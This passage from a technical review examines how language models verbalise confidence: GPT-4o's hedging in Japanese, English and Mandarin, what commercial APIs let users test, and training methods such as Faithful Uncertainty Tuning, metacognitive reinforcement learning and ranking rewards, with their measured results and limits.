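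Models hedge more in Japanese than in English. When GPT-4o had to express its confidence in its answers to MMLU questions, 59 per cent of these expressions were weak in Japanese and only about 4 per cent in English. But the estimated risk from its confident errors was still higher in Japanese, where 14.9 per cent of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Multiplying this by the 79 per cent willingness to rely on such wording gives a risk of 11.7 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent in English.

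These products are rough estimates because they combine error rates on MMLU with people's choices on geography questions. They also assume that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. GPT-4o followed the required format in only 29 per cent of its English replies, so the English figures come from a selected minority of replies. The comparison of reliance is more convincing because the same people read both languages.

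Native and advanced speakers of the same language also disagreed about what a phrase means. Three annotators per language sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.45 in English, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. The model's probabilities contain no information about how a particular reader interprets "probably". A decoder can choose a better phrase only if someone has measured how readers of the language interpret it.

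### Access through commercial services

The available corrections also depend on what a service lets its users see and change. Shen writes that deployed systems often don't provide token probabilities, while Yaldiz and colleagues write that most services do. But they cite only OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which can't establish what a reasoning model sold in 2026 offers. Providers can change what users can see and adjust from one model to the next, so one has to check the documentation for the exact model and record the date.

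Even a service that returns only text allows verbalized confidence, agreement among samples and rewriting of the finished reply.

When a service does offer a setting, users may want to test whether it has any effect. To test a logit bias, one can strongly suppress a word that the model almost always writes in reply to a certain prompt and see whether it disappears. To test temperature, one can compare how much repeated replies vary at a low and a high setting. If the model has reasoned before answering, the probabilities of the visible answer may be of limited use, for the reasons above.

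### What training can add

Training can teach a model to express its uncertainty without extra samples or access to its activations. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do this with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It trains a model on its own answers after adding suitable hedges:

1. Draw ten answers to each question from the original model.
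2. For each answer, compute the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Convert this share into a phrase. For example, 0.40 to 0.55 becomes "possible", 0.55 to 0.70 "likely", and anything above 0.90 "certain".
4. Either have a second model work the phrase into the answer or append a sentence such as "It is likely".
5. Fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

The first four steps are a decoding-time correction and could run on every new question. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the result in a single reply. This saves computation when many people use the model, but makes the hedges somewhat less accurate.

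Eikema and colleagues score how well a model's hedges match the agreement among its samples. A score of 0.5 means no relation and 1 is a perfect match. OLMo2-13B scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. FUT raised this to 0.78 when the hedges were part of the sentence and 0.73 when they followed it. The gains were similar on two other question-answering datasets. With Tülu3-8B, however, FUT scored 0.59 when the hedge was a separate sentence, no better than prompting for uncertainty.

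Generating the training data for both versions took 15 hours, and fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours per model on one H100 graphics processor. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. A reply counts as accurate if it contains the reference answer, so "It is unlikely that X was the director" would count as accurate if X was the director.

FUT doesn't need correct answers, which saves the work of collecting them but limits what it can fix. If a model repeats a misconception in all ten samples, the training data will present it as certain. The tuned model can also give odd replies when the samples disagree widely. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that the director was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley, which tells the user little about who the director was.

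Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, criticise FUT's fixed templates as repetitive and hard to apply to longer texts. Their model learns to give a numerical confidence for each sentence, and another language model then turns the numbers into hedges suited to the reader and the style of the text.

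The reward for each reply depends mainly on how closely its stated confidences match agreement among samples. It also includes terms for correct answers, calibration against those answers and the required format. The new element is that the model also predicts what share of its sentences will have well-matched confidences. If P is this prediction and G the actual share, the accuracy of the self-assessment is

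Z = 1 − (P − G)²

When a reply's confidences match better than average for its question, training multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If the model predicts 0.8 and the actual share is 0.6, the factor is 1.96. If it predicts 0.1 and the share is 0.9, the factor is 1.36. Training therefore rewards accurate self-assessment only in replies that do well on the main task.

Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63 per cent over standard reinforcement learning, with accuracy preserved across ten tasks. The 63 per cent figure is a relative gain in the best case, so it isn't directly comparable with FUT's scores. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those of the strongest baseline 96 per cent of the time on average, but they judged qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, not whether the confidence was justified.

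The method needs labelled answers and many sampled replies during training, and a second model to rewrite each reply when it is used. The correctness terms may discourage some errors that the model makes consistently, but the main target is still agreement among samples, which cannot reveal such errors.

Luo and colleagues train the ranking itself. They sort a batch of answers by stated confidence, then reward right answers and penalise wrong ones, with larger rewards and penalties for answers near the top. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts. Each value is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds, so lower is better.

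| Reward during training | Stated confidence | Agreement among eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Training on the ranking clearly improved stated confidence, but agreement among eight answers from the model trained only for correctness did better still. A user who can generate eight answers per question therefore gains little from training on the ranking, which is more useful to someone who can generate only one. Training with each of the three rewards took about 62 hours on four H100 processors.

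The ranking reward gave an ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the reward that included the Brier score. If labelled answers are available, a post-hoc map could lower the ranking reward's ECE while preserving its better ranking.

After training, a person still had to answer most of the medical questions. At the target accuracy of 75 per cent, the model trained on ranking could answer only 3.0 per cent of the test questions by itself, about 38 of 1,273, and got 78.9 per cent of them right. For the model trained with the Brier score, accuracy on the questions it answered by itself fell from 81.0 per cent in the validation set to 72.2 per cent in the test set, but it answered only about 20 questions in each, so a few answers could account for the difference.
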